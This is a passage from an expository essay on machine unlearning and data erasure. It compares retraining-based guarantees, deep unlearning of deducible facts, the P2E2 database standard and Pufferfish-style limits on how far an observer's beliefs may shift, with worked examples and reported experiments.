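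Their Proposition 5 covers the extreme case, in which one request arrives if and only if another person's records were in the training set. Anyone who sees the request arrive then knows that those records were in the training set without looking at a model, and no choice of ε can prevent this. The remedy is to merge dependent requests and delete the whole group at once. If the requests arrive at different times, the developer must certify them jointly, against a run that never included anyone in the group, which requires more noise. If all requests have the same size and belong to one group, the paper's formula implies that the noise eventually reaches about 1.6 times the level for independent requests with 51 correction steps per request, and over ten times that level with five.

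Assumption 5 resembles counterfactual exchangeability, but it concerns who asks for deletion, not what the retained data contain. If the patient decides to leave independently of all other patients, the assumption holds, but her prescription still reveals her illness. Benarroch and colleagues also show that their certificate holds without Assumption 5 if one takes the other requests as given, which is the same form as the guarantee that takes R as given. In both cases, the developer can prove a conditional claim without assuming independence, but must assume independence to drop the condition.

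They tested their method on the digits in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters labelled by writer, using a simple classifier and 279,306 images by 2,480 people. Over 100 deletions of whole writers at ε = 0.5, each request took 51 correction steps, compared with 200 for full retraining, and accuracy averaged 87.4 per cent, down from 88.4 per cent before any deletion. When up to three writers left together as an organisation and the developer merged their requests, average accuracy was between 86.0 and 87.2 per cent. For deletions of single images, five steps per request were enough to avoid any loss of accuracy, while Descent-to-Delete, a method certified against the usual reference, needed about 340. The independence assumption therefore saves many steps, although the two methods certify different things.

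Benarroch and colleagues then deliberately violated the assumption. An attacker who knew the algorithm and everyone else's records tried to tell from the final model whether a target user had been deleted from the training data or had never been in it. The researchers ran the process 1,024 times with the user and 1,024 times without, on images by 200 writers. The target was a "canary", an artificial user designed to leave a strong trace, whose 16 records were copies of one image with a wrong label. They deleted the canary either in one request or in several consecutive requests, each certified as if it came from an unrelated person.

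They measured the attack by μ, the gap between the attacker's average scores with and without the user, in standard deviations. The certificate allowed a μ of at most 0.30. At that limit, a randomly chosen run with the user has about a 58 per cent chance of scoring higher than one without.

| Requests used to delete the canary | μ reached by the attack | Chance that a run with the canary scores higher |
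|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 54.4% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 60.2% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 65.5% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 74.2% |

With eight requests, the attack reached about three times the certified level, although every request had a certificate. Each certificate compares the release with a run that still trained on the user's other images, so the small traces it permits can add up. For an ordinary writer with 101 images, μ never rose above 0.14, even with eight requests, so the failure is a worst case rather than typical. A company could also avoid it easily here, because all the images belonged to one user. It would be much harder to discover that people with separate accounts had left because of one another.

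### Requests that respond to the model

Benarroch and colleagues also assume that no deletion request depends on a released model. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a reason to doubt this. Security researchers might publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, which would make those people more likely to ask for deletion. The paper offers algorithms, including some for neural networks, that still guarantee a close match to retraining under such requests.

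Chourasia and Shah (2022) show in *Forget Unlearning* that even a perfect match can fail to protect the deleted record. In their example, the "model" is the sum of the numbers in a database. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number leaves. An observer knows this rule and wants to learn whether one deleted number was −1 or 1, but sees only the sum published after the deletions.

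| | If the number was −1 | If the number was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original database | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Numbers deleted | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The developer retrains exactly, so ε is zero, yet the final sum reveals the deleted number with certainty. The other two numbers were originally −2 and 2 in both cases, so they revealed nothing about the deleted number. They came to depend on it only when users reacted to a sum that included it. In a more realistic case, a published model reveals that one person was in its training data, and many members of his group then leave. An observer who sees how poorly the next model represents that group can infer that he belonged to it.

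This is a more serious problem for the narrow view than the patient's prescription, because her entry in the hospital's files had no effect on the pharmacy's record. Here the deleted number determined which numbers stayed, so its influence survives in R and in every model retrained on R. Retraining therefore fails to do the one thing the narrow view requires, which is to remove the influence of F. The conditional guarantee still holds, since someone who has seen which number was left learns nothing more from the final sum. But one can no longer defend it by saying that R came from other people independently of the deleted record. Deletion-as-control avoids the contradiction by narrowing the promise further, since it allows the effects that a person's data have already had on others.

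Chourasia and Shah instead require differential privacy for the records still in the database. If no published model depends much on any one record, users' reactions to the models cannot depend much on it either. They prove that if a method has this property and a deletion guarantee for requests that ignore the models, it also has a deletion guarantee for requests that respond to them. Their guarantee compares the release with any random outcome independent of the deleted record, not necessarily a retrained model. They also forbid hidden caches of earlier computations, because these can leak a deleted record gradually over many releases even if each release on its own resembles a retrained model.

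The FEMNIST results give some idea of how much differential privacy can reduce accuracy. When Benarroch and colleagues applied it to each writer's data as a whole during training, accuracy at ε = 0.5 was at best 79.6 per cent, nearly nine points below the ordinary model. At ε = 1 it was 87.5 per cent, so the loss depends heavily on how strict the privacy limit has to be.

### What people who ask for deletion want

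Even if all requests are independent, the narrow promise may not be what people want from a right to be forgotten. In 2014, Mario Costeja González won a case against Google Spain and had outdated information about his financial difficulties removed from its search results. The dispute was about what people could find by searching for him. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes this kind of mismatch more generally, between unlearning methods and what people hope they will achieve for law and policy. Some of those hopes concern what a model's parameters contain and others what it outputs, and the paper argues that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to control a generative model's behaviour.

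Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, approach the question through ethics. They compare exact retraining to never knowing something (or forgetting it exactly), approximate unlearning to forgetting it imperfectly, and output filters to knowing it but not acting on it. They argue that people may sometimes justly demand the strongest of these, exact retraining, from developers. It would be unreasonable to demand that a friend erase all memory of an embarrassing evening, because people cannot do this, but developers can retrain a model.

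In one of Aslam and colleagues' invented cases, anonymous forum posts falsely accuse a man named Dorian of fraud. The posts have disappeared from the web, but a language model trained on them still repeats the accusation. Because the accusation never spread beyond those posts, retraining without them would remove it. If a retained news article had quoted the posts, a retrained model might repeat the accusation, and "never knowing" would no longer describe that model. They can therefore equate exact retraining with never knowing only when the model cannot learn the same information from the retained data.

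Their discussion of the image generator Stable Diffusion concerns artists who asked for roughly what retraining provides. They demanded that Stability AI, the company behind it, take their works out of the training data. The company was evidently able to retrain, since it retrained version 2.0 without explicit images, but it did not grant even this narrow request. Its founder confirmed that it kept the artists' works. Retraining without those works as well would have met the demand, though the model might still have learned to imitate some of the styles from other people's pictures.

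A defender of the narrow view can reply that companies can at least keep this promise. The hospital controls its training data and can show that it has retrained without a record, but it cannot show that nobody will ever work out the patient's illness. A neighbour might do so after seeing her at a neurologist's. If the hospital promised secrecy and failed, she could be worse off than with a more modest promise, because she might have relied on the promise of secrecy.

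She can also ask the hospital to delete the prescription, and the guarantee would then cover both records. But she would have to work out which of her records reveal her diagnosis, and she may not know which ones the hospital holds. Aslam and colleagues raise a similar objection to Stability AI's later opt-out scheme, which left artists to tag their own images for removal. The hospital could help by telling her, when it confirms the deletion, that it still holds a prescription from which the model can infer her diagnosis. Without that warning, she could easily take a true statement about one record as a promise that the model can no longer reveal her illness.

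## The view that whatever implies a fact must go with it

Besides warning the patient, the hospital could delete her prescription along with her diagnosis, which would remove the evidence from which the model infers her illness. On a second view of unlearning, every deletion request covers the fact and therefore also any retained data that together imply it.

Suppose a shop deletes a customer's age from her profile but keeps her date of birth. Anyone who opens the profile can work out her age, so the shop has not forgotten it in any sense that matters to her. A second shop stores dates of birth but never had a column for age. If a customer there asks it to delete her age, the narrow view leaves it with nothing to do, although both shops know the same things about their customers. The effect of a request would then depend on how the database was laid out, whereas a promise about the fact itself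 treats both customers alike.

A trained model can make the deduction for a user who lacks the knowledge and makes no effort. This weakens the possible reply that deduction takes effort and knowledge, and that a company isn't responsible for what clever readers work out. The law also gives the second view some support. *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that some regulations require companies to prevent the reconstruction of deleted data "in an intelligible form".

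This view requires deleting true and useful data, including data that nobody asked to delete. A shop that erases a customer's date of birth, for example, can no longer check whether the customer is old enough to buy wine. Logicians were working on how much has to be deleted, and who should decide, long before anyone trained a large neural network.

### Giving up a belief

In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson asked how someone should stop believing a statement q without adopting any new belief, an operation they called contraction. They assumed that a person believes everything that follows from her beliefs, so removing q alone is not enough. If she still believes p and "if p then q", she is still committed to q. After contraction, her remaining beliefs should not imply q, unless q is a logical truth, which follows from anything.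 She should also give up no more than necessary. To achieve this, they consider every subset of her old beliefs that does not imply q but would if any other old belief were added. They then select the best of these subsets and keep the beliefs that the selected subsets share.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Kernel Contraction* (1994) describes how to give up a belief q by first identifying the beliefs that imply it. Hansson works with a list of beliefs, without adding everything that follows from them, which makes his version a better fit for a database or a training set. A kernel for q is a set of listed beliefs that implies q but would no longer imply it if any member were missing. To give up q, one must remove at least one member of every kernel.

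Suppose a family register contains five entries: Ann's mother is Carol, Bob's mother is Carol, Ann's father is Dan, Bob's father is Dan, and Ann and Bob are siblings. Anyone who reads it knows that people with the same mother or the same father are siblings. Ann asks the registrar to delete the sibling entry. Three kernels, or minimal sets of entries, imply that fact: the sibling entry itself, the two entries about mothers, and the two about fathers. The registrar must therefore delete the sibling entry, one entry about mothers and one about fathers. There are four ways to do this, and each also removes two true facts that Ann didn't ask to delete.

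Logic gives no reason to prefer any of the four. Someone who comes to doubt q usually has some idea which of her reasons for it is weakest, and theories of contraction represent this by ranking her beliefs according to how firmly she holds them. The registrar has no such ranking, because all four entries about parents are true. Fernández–Duque, Nepomuceno–Fernández and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Forgetting complex propositions* that a ranking by plausibility is natural for beliefs but not for possibilities that someone knows to be false. They therefore consider every minimal way of forgetting a compound statement, and a conclusion holds afterwards only if it holds in all of them. For example, someone who knew that Carol is the mother of both Ann and Bob, and then forgets whether this is so, still knows that Carol is the mother of one of them, but which one she remembers depends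 on the way of forgetting.

A registrar has to pick one way, and small additions to the rules can change what it costs. Suppose the register also records that Carol and Dan are married, and that readers assume a mother's husband is the father of her children and a father's wife is their mother. These assumptions are wrong for some families, but people make them. Now Ann's mother, Bob's father and the marriage together imply that Ann and Bob are siblings, and so do Ann's father, Bob's mother and the marriage. The minimal ways to block the conclusion become these:

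| Entries to delete besides the sibling entry | True facts lost |
|---|---|
| Ann's mother, Ann's father | 2 |
| Bob's mother, Bob's father | 2 |
| Ann's mother, Bob's father, the marriage | 3 |
| Ann's father, Bob's mother, the marriage | 3 |

The registrar cannot trim any of the four without making it possible to infer the conclusion again, so all four are minimal in the logician's sense, even though two of them give up more than the others. The first also leaves Bob's entries alone, so it seems the fairest choice if Ann made the request.

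### Deep unlearning

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. In its example, a model has learned that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross. If a developer removes only the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child, anyone who extracts the other two facts can still deduce it.

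Let K be the set of facts that the model knows before unlearning, and let Σ be a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. The deductive closure Ω(K, Σ) contains K and everything that the rules yield when someone applies them as often as possible. Suppose a developer wants to remove a fact k, and the unlearning method in fact removes a set of facts U. The method deeply unlearns k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, Σ)

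that is, if k does not follow from the facts that are left. Unlearning is superficial if the method removes k but k still follows. U is a minimal deep unlearning set if it meets the condition and no smaller set inside it does. In the family register, each row of the table, together with the sibling entry, is a minimal deep unlearning set.

Wu and colleagues find such sets with a randomised algorithm:

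1. Mark the target fact and list every way in which the rules yield it. Wherever none of the premises has a mark yet, choose one at random and mark it.
2. Do the same for each newly marked fact, since the rules might otherwise restore it. Continue until there are no new marks, then set aside any marked facts that were not in K to begin with.
3. Go through the marked facts in random order and unmark each one that can return without making the target deducible.
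4. Start again with different random choices and collect the sets that result.

The first two steps are enough for deep unlearning. Once they are complete, every way of deducing a marked fact needs another marked fact as a premise, so no marked fact can be deduced from the unmarked facts alone. The third step makes the set of marked facts minimal. Returning facts to the model can only add to what can be deduced from it, so a fact that cannot be returned at one point in this step cannot be returned later.

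In the register, the algorithm might first mark Ann's mother and Bob's father. The marriage would let a reader restore both, so it might also mark Ann's father and the marriage, for a total of four true facts. If it then tries to return the marriage first and Bob's father second, it succeeds with both, and only Ann's two parents stay out. If it returns Ann's father first, the other three have to stay out. The register can therefore lose two or three of the same four marked facts, depending only on the order in which the algorithm checks them.

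Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm on an invented family network of 100 people with 400 relationships and 48 rules. For more than half of the target facts, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten. If the sets did not overlap, about forty such requests would remove all 400 relationships.

Wu and colleagues grade an unlearning method by its recall, the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Its accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still knows. Any set of removals that blocks the target contains a complete minimal set, so a recall below 1 means that the target still follows from what is left. The 0.8 threshold they use to compare methods therefore measures progress, since a method can reach it while the target is still deducible. None of the four methods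 they tested reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy.

The definition is stricter than the argument about the shop requires. The customer's age follows from the date of birth in one step, but the deductive closure also includes conclusions that take a thousand. A fact that takes very many steps to deduce may be safe in practice, at least from people, and deleting data to prevent the deduction would then protect nobody. A developer could limit the number of steps, but the right limit would depend on who is asking and what tools they have.

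The definition is also too weak in one respect, because it concerns only whether k itself follows. Suppose the retained data prove that a deleted salary was in band B3 or band B4. "B4" does not follow, so the method has deeply unlearned it, but an observer can still rule out every other band, and κ is infinite. To hide a value completely, a developer would also have to remove whatever rules out the other values.

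### Going back to the moment before insertion

Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues count such partial inferences, but only if they became possible after the company stored the value. Their standard is pre-insertion post-erasure equivalence, or P2E2. In their example, a database contains a rule that people in Irvine have the area code 714 or 949. A company first stores Alice's area code, 949, and later her city, Irvine. If it deletes the area code and keeps the city, readers can narrow the code down to two possibilities, which they could not do before the company stored it. P2E2 therefore requires the company to delete the city too. If the company had stored the city first, readers could have narrowed the code down before the company stored it, so the company could keep the city.

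The exact definition works on single cells of a database. The company supplies rules, each of which names one cell, called the head, and one or more cells on which its value depends, called the tail. The rules can be strict, like the one about Irvine, or can record a correlation, and they need not describe what the dependence looks like. Let dep(c | D) be the set of dependencies that bear on cell c when the database is in state D, whether directly or through a chain of rules. A dependency drops out of this set as soon as one of its cells is empty. P2E2 holds for a cell c that contained the value v if

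dep(c | D_after with v put back) ⊆ dep(c | D_insertion)

where D_after is the database after the deletion and D_insertion is the database when the company stored c. The company puts v back only for the purpose of the comparison. Every dependency that would then bear on v must already have existed when v first arrived.

In the hospital, this makes the outcome depend on the order of events. If a doctor diagnosed the patient and then prescribed levodopa, the prescription must be removed along with the diagnosis. If the patient was already taking levodopa when she first came to the hospital, and a nurse entered the prescription before a doctor entered the diagnosis, the prescription may stay. The two patients' files may otherwise be identical, and the model will infer Parkinson's for the second patient as easily as it did for the first before her request.

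A theorem in the paper and the algorithm treat values that arrive together differently. The theorem counts a dependency as new only if one of its cells arrived after the target, so the rest of a row entered all at once would not count as new. The algorithm checks whether anyone could have used the dependency just before the target arrived, so the rest of the row does count as new. The algorithm's test suits the salary table, where a clerk probably entered the level and the pay band in the same minute.

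### Choosing the extra deletions

To apply P2E2, the company starts from the target cell and follows the rules outwards, collecting every dependency that was not there before the target arrived. For each collected dependency whose head is a deleted cell, it must also delete at least one cell from the tail. That cell then needs the same protection as the target, so the process repeats. Each cell has a weight, and the aim is to find a sufficient set of deletions with the lowest total weight. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

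If the rules contain no cycles, a simple exact method adds up the required deletions from the far end of each chain. In one of the paper's examples, two rules let someone infer the target. The company can break the first by deleting cell a or cell b, and the second by deleting cell c or cell d. No rule lets someone infer b or c. Two other rules let someone infer a, each from one cell, so deleting a means deleting three cells in all. A chain of two cells leads to d, so deleting d also means deleting three. The method selects b and c, for a total of three deletions including the target. Selecting a and d would have required seven. A faster greedy version avoids building all the chains, but it may select a cell like a or d before counting the further deletions that cell requires.

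Chakraborty and colleagues tested the methods on five datasets by erasing 100 random cells for each type of personal data that the rules covered. They compared P2E2 with three simpler policies that ignore when each value arrived. The first deletes every dependent cell, as a cascading delete in an ordinary database would. The second deletes one cell for each dependency, and the third deletes a minimal set of cells that breaks every dependency.

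| Dataset | Rules | Extra cells under P2E2 | Minimal set, ignoring insertion times | One cell per dependency | All dependent cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X | 11 | 0.29 | 321.1 | 517.8 | 837.2 |
| Synthetic tax records | 10 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 6.6 | 6.93 |
| Campus sensors | 5 | 5.43 | 1,021.8 | 1,021.8 | 1,021.8 |
| Conference submissions | 3 | 3.78 | 74.5 | 721.7 | 815.0 |
| Business orders | 6 | 17.63 | 722.2 | 722.2 | 722.2 |

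The figures are averages per erased cell and exclude that cell. A single erasure took a small fraction of a second on the first three datasets and at most about two seconds on the others. The greedy version found equally small sets on four datasets and deleted an average of 4.2 cells instead of 4.07 on the tax records.

Almost all of the reduction in deletions comes from using insertion times rather than from choosing a minimal set. On the posts from X, choosing a minimal set reduces the deletions from 837 to 321, and ignoring data inserted before the target reduces them to less than one. On the tax records, where all of a person's data arrive together, insertion times make no difference. For the business orders, the rules are links between tables, which databases can already handle through cascading deletion, so the 17.63 cells are hardly an extra burden. The researchers wrote the rules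 for X and the campus sensors by hand, and a longer list would have left the number of deletions the same or increased it. The low averages thus show that P2E2 requires few extra deletions for the dependencies that somebody listed, which may not be all that exist.

Deleting data can also require extra work to recompute totals. If a site displays how many likes a user has received, it has to update that number after deleting one of her posts, because the old total would help to reconstruct what was deleted. Companies can reduce this work if they know in advance when data will expire. The researchers avoided between 25 and 90 per cent of the deletions on most datasets, but none on the tax records, when all erasures followed a schedule instead of arriving on demand.

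P2E2 also requires the company to find any dependent data that should be deleted, a task that Garg and colleagues leave to the user. To do this, the company needs a list of rules and a record of when every value arrived, and it has to work out what has changed since then.

### How this differs from retraining

P2E2 is a condition on stored data, while (ε,δ)-unlearning is a condition on a model. P2E2 also changes R, which is fixed in the standard definition. If the company deletes an extra set S to satisfy P2E2, it keeps R \ S, and a model that satisfies both conditions should resemble A(R \ S). A developer can achieve this with existing methods by using F ∪ S as the forget set.

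Neither condition implies the other. A hospital that retrains its model on R, which still contains the later prescription, has unlearned the diagnosis exactly but violates P2E2. If the hospital instead deletes both entries from its database and keeps the old model, the database satisfies P2E2, but both entries still influence the model.

The two standards also compare the result with different worlds. In the world of A(R), the diagnosis was never in the training data, but everything else is as it is today, including whatever the hospital later learned about the patient. The baseline for P2E2 is what readers could have inferred about the diagnosis on the day it arrived. New data may stay if no rule connects them with the diagnosis. In their 2026 paper on deletion in databases, Chakraborty and colleagues describe this as a rollback, which removes the additional inferences that storage made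 possible but isn't meant to erase what people could already infer or know from elsewhere.

### Whose data must go

The most serious objection to the view is that Ann's request may cause Bob to lose a true entry about his own mother, which he may need and never asked anyone to remove. The same objection applies to the business orders, since customers and suppliers can both delete data and the same order may matter to both.

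Minimality answers part of this objection, because blocking a deduction requires deleting only one premise, and the company can often choose one about the person who made the request. The hospital can hide the patient's illness by deleting her levodopa prescription, while keeping the thousands of other patients' files from which the model learned what the drug is for. A company can enforce this preference by setting a higher penalty for deleting other people's records, in which case the registrar will always delete the two entries about Ann. In the tax records, every rule connects values within one row, so all the extra deletions are from the row of the person who asked.

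The patient may still lose a record she needs, because her doctors have to know what she takes. The hospital can avoid this when removing the fact from a model, by deleting the prescription from the training data and keeping it in her medical file, but not when removing the fact from the file itself. Sometimes none of the records that imply the fact belong to the person who asked for its removal. If an inherited disease in the patient's mother reveals the fact, the hospital can only delete the mother's record, which she may have good reasons to keep.

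The pre-insertion reference answers another part. It protects all data that were already there when the value arrived, and the experiments show how much data that can be. But it gives up the argument that made the view attractive. The customer whose shop kept her date of birth could see that the shop could still calculate her age, and learning that it had stored the date of birth first would not comfort her. Someone who holds that a deducible fact has not been forgotten should accept deep unlearning and all the deletions it requires. P2E2 suits a more modest claim, that a person should end up no worse off for having let the company store the value.

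That claim is easier to defend to Bob. If his data were there first, he did nothing to expose Ann, and she gains no claim on his records by sharing a fact and then withdrawing it. The claim is harder to defend when his data came later, because P2E2 may then require deleting them even though he is no more to blame. An entry's arrival date helps establish what storage made possible, but is little help in deciding who should bear the loss.

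### When nothing implies the fact

All of this assumes that some set of retained facts implies the forgotten one, but evidence often only makes it more likely. In the earlier yes/no example, each of the three retained records matches the true answer with probability 0.8. No number of such records implies the answer, so there are no kernels to break. With only strict rules in Σ, deep unlearning would leave all three records in place, and an observer who finds that they agree would still reach odds of 64 to 1.

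P2E2 accepts correlations as rules, but what must be deleted depends on how the rules are written. If three records appear in three separate rules, one in each, the company must delete all three. If they appear together in the tail of a single rule, it must delete only one, because a dependency with an empty cell no longer counts. If the two remaining records agree, the odds are still 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. Removing one premise stops a deduction that needs all of its premises, but when one piece of statistical evidence is removed, each remaining piece still counts as much as before.

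A threshold does not solve the problem either. Suppose the company treats a correlation as a rule only if it can shift the odds by more than a factor of five. Each of the three records shifts them by a factor of four, so the company keeps them all. If it lowers the threshold to three, it deletes them all. But to hold the total shift below five, it could keep exactly one. Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty with yes-or-no models of dependence, which delete too much if they treat weak links as certain, but may let many weak links add up to a serious leak if they ignore them. They list weighted dependencies as an open problem, along with rules that nobody has listed and deletions whose pattern is itself a clue.

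Ordinary learning is the extreme case for this view. For an observer who knows nothing of the company's pay rule, 99 colleagues at the same level in band B4 raise the odds that e5 is in B4 from even to 100 to 1. To lower those odds to 4 to 1, the company would have to delete 96 of the 99 salaries. If the observer already knew the rule, the company could keep all 99. How much the company must delete therefore depends on what the observer already believes and how far the company may let those beliefs shift, neither of which can be determined from a list of implications.

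## The view that a guarantee should limit what observers can learn

A third view is that a guarantee should specify the observer's beliefs and how far they may shift. A company could promise, for example, that whatever it releases will multiply an observer's odds on a deleted fact by at most four, without claiming that nobody can infer the fact. An observer who starts at even odds can then end no higher than 80 per cent, and one who starts at one per cent no higher than 3.9 per cent.

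The argument for such a limit is that exchangeability fails whenever there is any dependence, however weak. It fails for a patient whose postcode makes an illness one per cent more likely, just as it does for the patient who takes levodopa. Records about people who live, work or fall ill near one another nearly always contain a little information about each other, so a guarantee that holds only when κ is exactly zero would hardly ever apply.

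Regulators already set numerical limits for a related risk. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend a re-identification probability of at most 0.09 for clinical data. This limits how often an intruder can match a person to a record, rather than how much an observer's belief about her illness can shift, but it shows that an authority can choose a figure and hold companies to it.

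The limit applies to the shift in an observer's belief rather than to the final belief because the observer may already be fairly sure of the answer from other sources, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out.

### No protection without assumptions

A cautious company might want its limit to hold against every observer, whatever they believe about how the data arose. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's no-free-lunch theorem from 2011, which they restate in *Pufferfish*, rules this out for any useful release.

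Take any two different databases, D₁ and D₂. At least one person's record must differ between them, in its content or in whether it is there at all. Now imagine an observer who is certain that the true database is one of these two. For this observer, learning that person's record is the same as learning which database is real. If the release may shift the odds on the record by at most e^ε, it may shift the odds between the databases by no more than that, so

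P(M(D₁) = ω) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) = ω)

where M is the algorithm that produces the release and ω is any possible output. The same reasoning works for every pair of databases. The hospital would have to publish nearly the same thing whether none of its patients had Parkinson's or all of them did. When ε is small, Kifer and Machanavajjhala call this a total lack of utility.

A looser limit, such as a factor of four, would let the hospital publish one yes/no answer about its patients and get it right 80 per cent of the time. If it published 100 such answers about different patients, and randomised each one separately, each could be right only about 50.3 per cent of the time, because the factors multiply and each answer is limited to a factor of the hundredth root of four.

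The theorem is about protecting every record in the database, but the same problem arises when protecting a single deleted value. An observer may believe that F contained f if the retained data are r, and f′ if they are r′. Since someone could hold this belief about any r and r′, hiding the deleted value from every observer would require the released model to be nearly independent of R. The patient's request would then make the model useless to everyone else.

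Even ordinary beliefs can undermine a guarantee that limits what observers can learn. Suppose a colleague knows that a woman earns exactly 2,000 euros more than the average in her department. He can work out her salary from any accurate report of the average, even if her own record was deleted before the calculation. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, showed that a useful release cannot protect people against arbitrary background knowledge. Whoever defines the guarantee therefore has to decide which beliefs it covers.

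### Pufferfish

In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework, an expert in the data's field specifies three things. The first is a set of secrets, which are statements that someone might want to hide, such as "Bob has cancer". The second is a set of pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart. If the expert lists the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but leaves out the pair "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy", a release may reveal that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. The third is a set Θ of probability distributions over databases. Each distribution θ in Θ represents one observer's beliefs about how the data arose, including any links between records.

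An algorithm M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if

P(M(Data) = ω | s, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(M(Data) = ω | s′, θ)

for every output ω, every θ in Θ, and every listed pair s and s′, taken in either order. A distribution that rules out s or s′ from the start doesn't count. The probabilities cover both the randomness in M and the observer's uncertainty about the data. By Bayes' rule, the inequality means that no observer in Θ can change their odds between s and s′ by more than a factor of e^ε. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) uses a version with an additive δ, like the one in (ε,δ)-unlearning.

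Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish, equivalent to it when Θ contains exactly the distributions in which people's records, and their presence in the data, are independent. If Θ contains any other distribution, some differentially private algorithms let an observer's odds change by more than a factor of e^ε.

Published work on unlearning does not seem to use Pufferfish, so applying it to a deletion request takes some translation. Let the secrets be the possible contents of F, and let every two of them form a pair. Let M be the whole process that leads from the original data to the released model m, including training, the removal of F and of any further data, and the unlearning algorithm. The guarantee is then a limit β such that, for all contents f and f′ and every θ in Θ,

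P(m | F = f, θ) ≤ e^β · P(m | F = f′, θ)

Bai and colleagues count trained models among the outputs that Pufferfish covers, so the framework needs no change. By the earlier calculation with κ, pure ε-unlearning satisfies this inequality with β = 2ε + κ if κ is the largest dependence under any θ in Θ and the request itself reveals nothing. A developer who previously needed κ = 0 can now choose β and check whether the dependence in the data is low enough to meet it.

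If they don't, the developer can delete more data or make the model depend less on the data that stay. The second remedy conflicts with using a retrained model as the reference. A model retrained on R predicts the patient's illness as confidently as R permits, so a hospital that makes this prediction less informative moves its model away from A(R) and may violate (ε,δ)-unlearning to keep its promise about her diagnosis.

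The translated guarantee also covers effects that F had on other people before its deletion. Kifer and Machanavajjhala contrast their approach with a definition based only on whether an observer can detect the deletion of a record. They note that a person in a social network can influence others, and deleting her data afterwards may not hide that influence. If θ describes how users react to a published model, the guarantee covers the earlier example in which users' departures revealed a deleted number. Chourasia and Shah prove that protection in such cases also depends on the privacy of the people who stay. If someone can test from the published models whether another person's record was in the data, no deletion guarantee can exceed a certain level of protection once people make requests in response to those models.

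### Three records and a limit of four

In the earlier example of the yes/no fact, each of the three retained records matches the truth with probability 0.8, and an observer who sees all three can reach odds of 64 to 1. If the company has promised that its release will multiply an observer's odds by at most four, it could delete two of the records. It could also keep all three but reverse each one at random with a probability of about 31 per cent, or publish only the majority answer and reverse it at random 12 per cent of the time. The table shows the largest factor by which each release can multiply the odds, and what happens if the company has underestimated how often a record matches the truth.

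| What the observer sees | Records match 80% of the time | 90% | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three records | 64 | 729 | No limit |
| One record | 4 | 9 | No limit |
| All three, each reversed with probability 31% | 4 | 6.5 | 10.9 |
| The majority answer | 8.6 | 34.7 | No limit |
| The majority answer, reversed with probability 12% | 4 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Deletion and noise both meet the limit in the first column, but noise reveals less to an observer who knows exactly how a record and the fact are related. A single record that always matches the truth reveals it completely to that observer, while a noisy record still leaves doubt. The company must draw the noise once and keep it, because an observer could average away fresh noise by repeating the query many times.

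The third row also illustrates the theorem about differential privacy. Reversing a record with a probability of 31 per cent gives it differential privacy with a factor of about 2.2. The observer's odds on the deleted fact can still change by a factor of four, because three records provide evidence about it.

An average measure would hide much of this. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026), a paper on systems with a lasting memory of the documents they process, defines deletion leakage as the mutual information between the deleted evidence and what the system holds afterwards. By this measure, for an observer who starts at even odds, the three exact records leak 0.59 bits and a single record leaks 0.28 bits. A company with a limit of 0.6 bits could keep all three, even though they agree in just over half of all cases and then move the observer's odds to 64 to 1.

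### Limits on belief in a database

Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose a similar contract for deletion in databases. They write π for an observer's initial belief about the deleted value and π′ for the observer's belief after seeing the remaining data and the deletion pattern. The deletion pattern is whatever the deletion itself reveals, such as which other items are gone. The contract limits how far π′ can differ from π, measured against a stated reference point. One natural choice is P2E2's baseline, the moment before the company stored the value.

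They leave open the starting point for measuring how far an observer's belief moves. Suppose the company lets the odds change by at most a factor of four, and all three records agree. If two of them were in the database before the deleted value arrived, someone with access at that time could already have reached odds of 16 to 1. The third record raises the odds to 64 to 1, a factor of four, so a company that measures from 16 to 1 may keep all three, and an observer ends up 98.5 per cent confident. If the company instead measures from even odds, before anyone has seen any of the records, it can keep only one, and the observer ends up 80 per cent confident.

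If the guarantee covers what observers learn from the pattern of deletions, it can force a company to delete data that look harmless. When the three records disagree, two of them cancel out and the odds move by a factor of only four. A company might therefore delete two records only when all three agree and otherwise keep them all, which would reduce the average from two deletions per request to about one. But an observer who knows this policy and finds two records missing can conclude that they agreed with the remaining one, which brings the odds back to 64 to 1. To keep its promise by deletion, the company must choose the two records without looking at their contents and delete them even when the three disagree.

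The company must also keep checking after the deletion. A fourth record that matches the truth with probability 0.8 may arrive a month later and move the odds by another factor of four. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore treat erasure as a property that a system has to maintain as data and models change. New data can also lower the risk, so the company can't find the total risk by adding up the leaks.

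No existing system offers such a contract. Most of the deletion mechanisms that Chakraborty and colleagues survey control only the data that remain visible, and none uses the weighted dependencies that a limit on odds would require. They propose, as a research goal, a planner that would find the smallest set of changes within a given limit and issue a certificate showing why the limit holds. Even with such a planner, a contract based on listed dependencies would need to allow for unlisted ones.

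### Marginal unlearning

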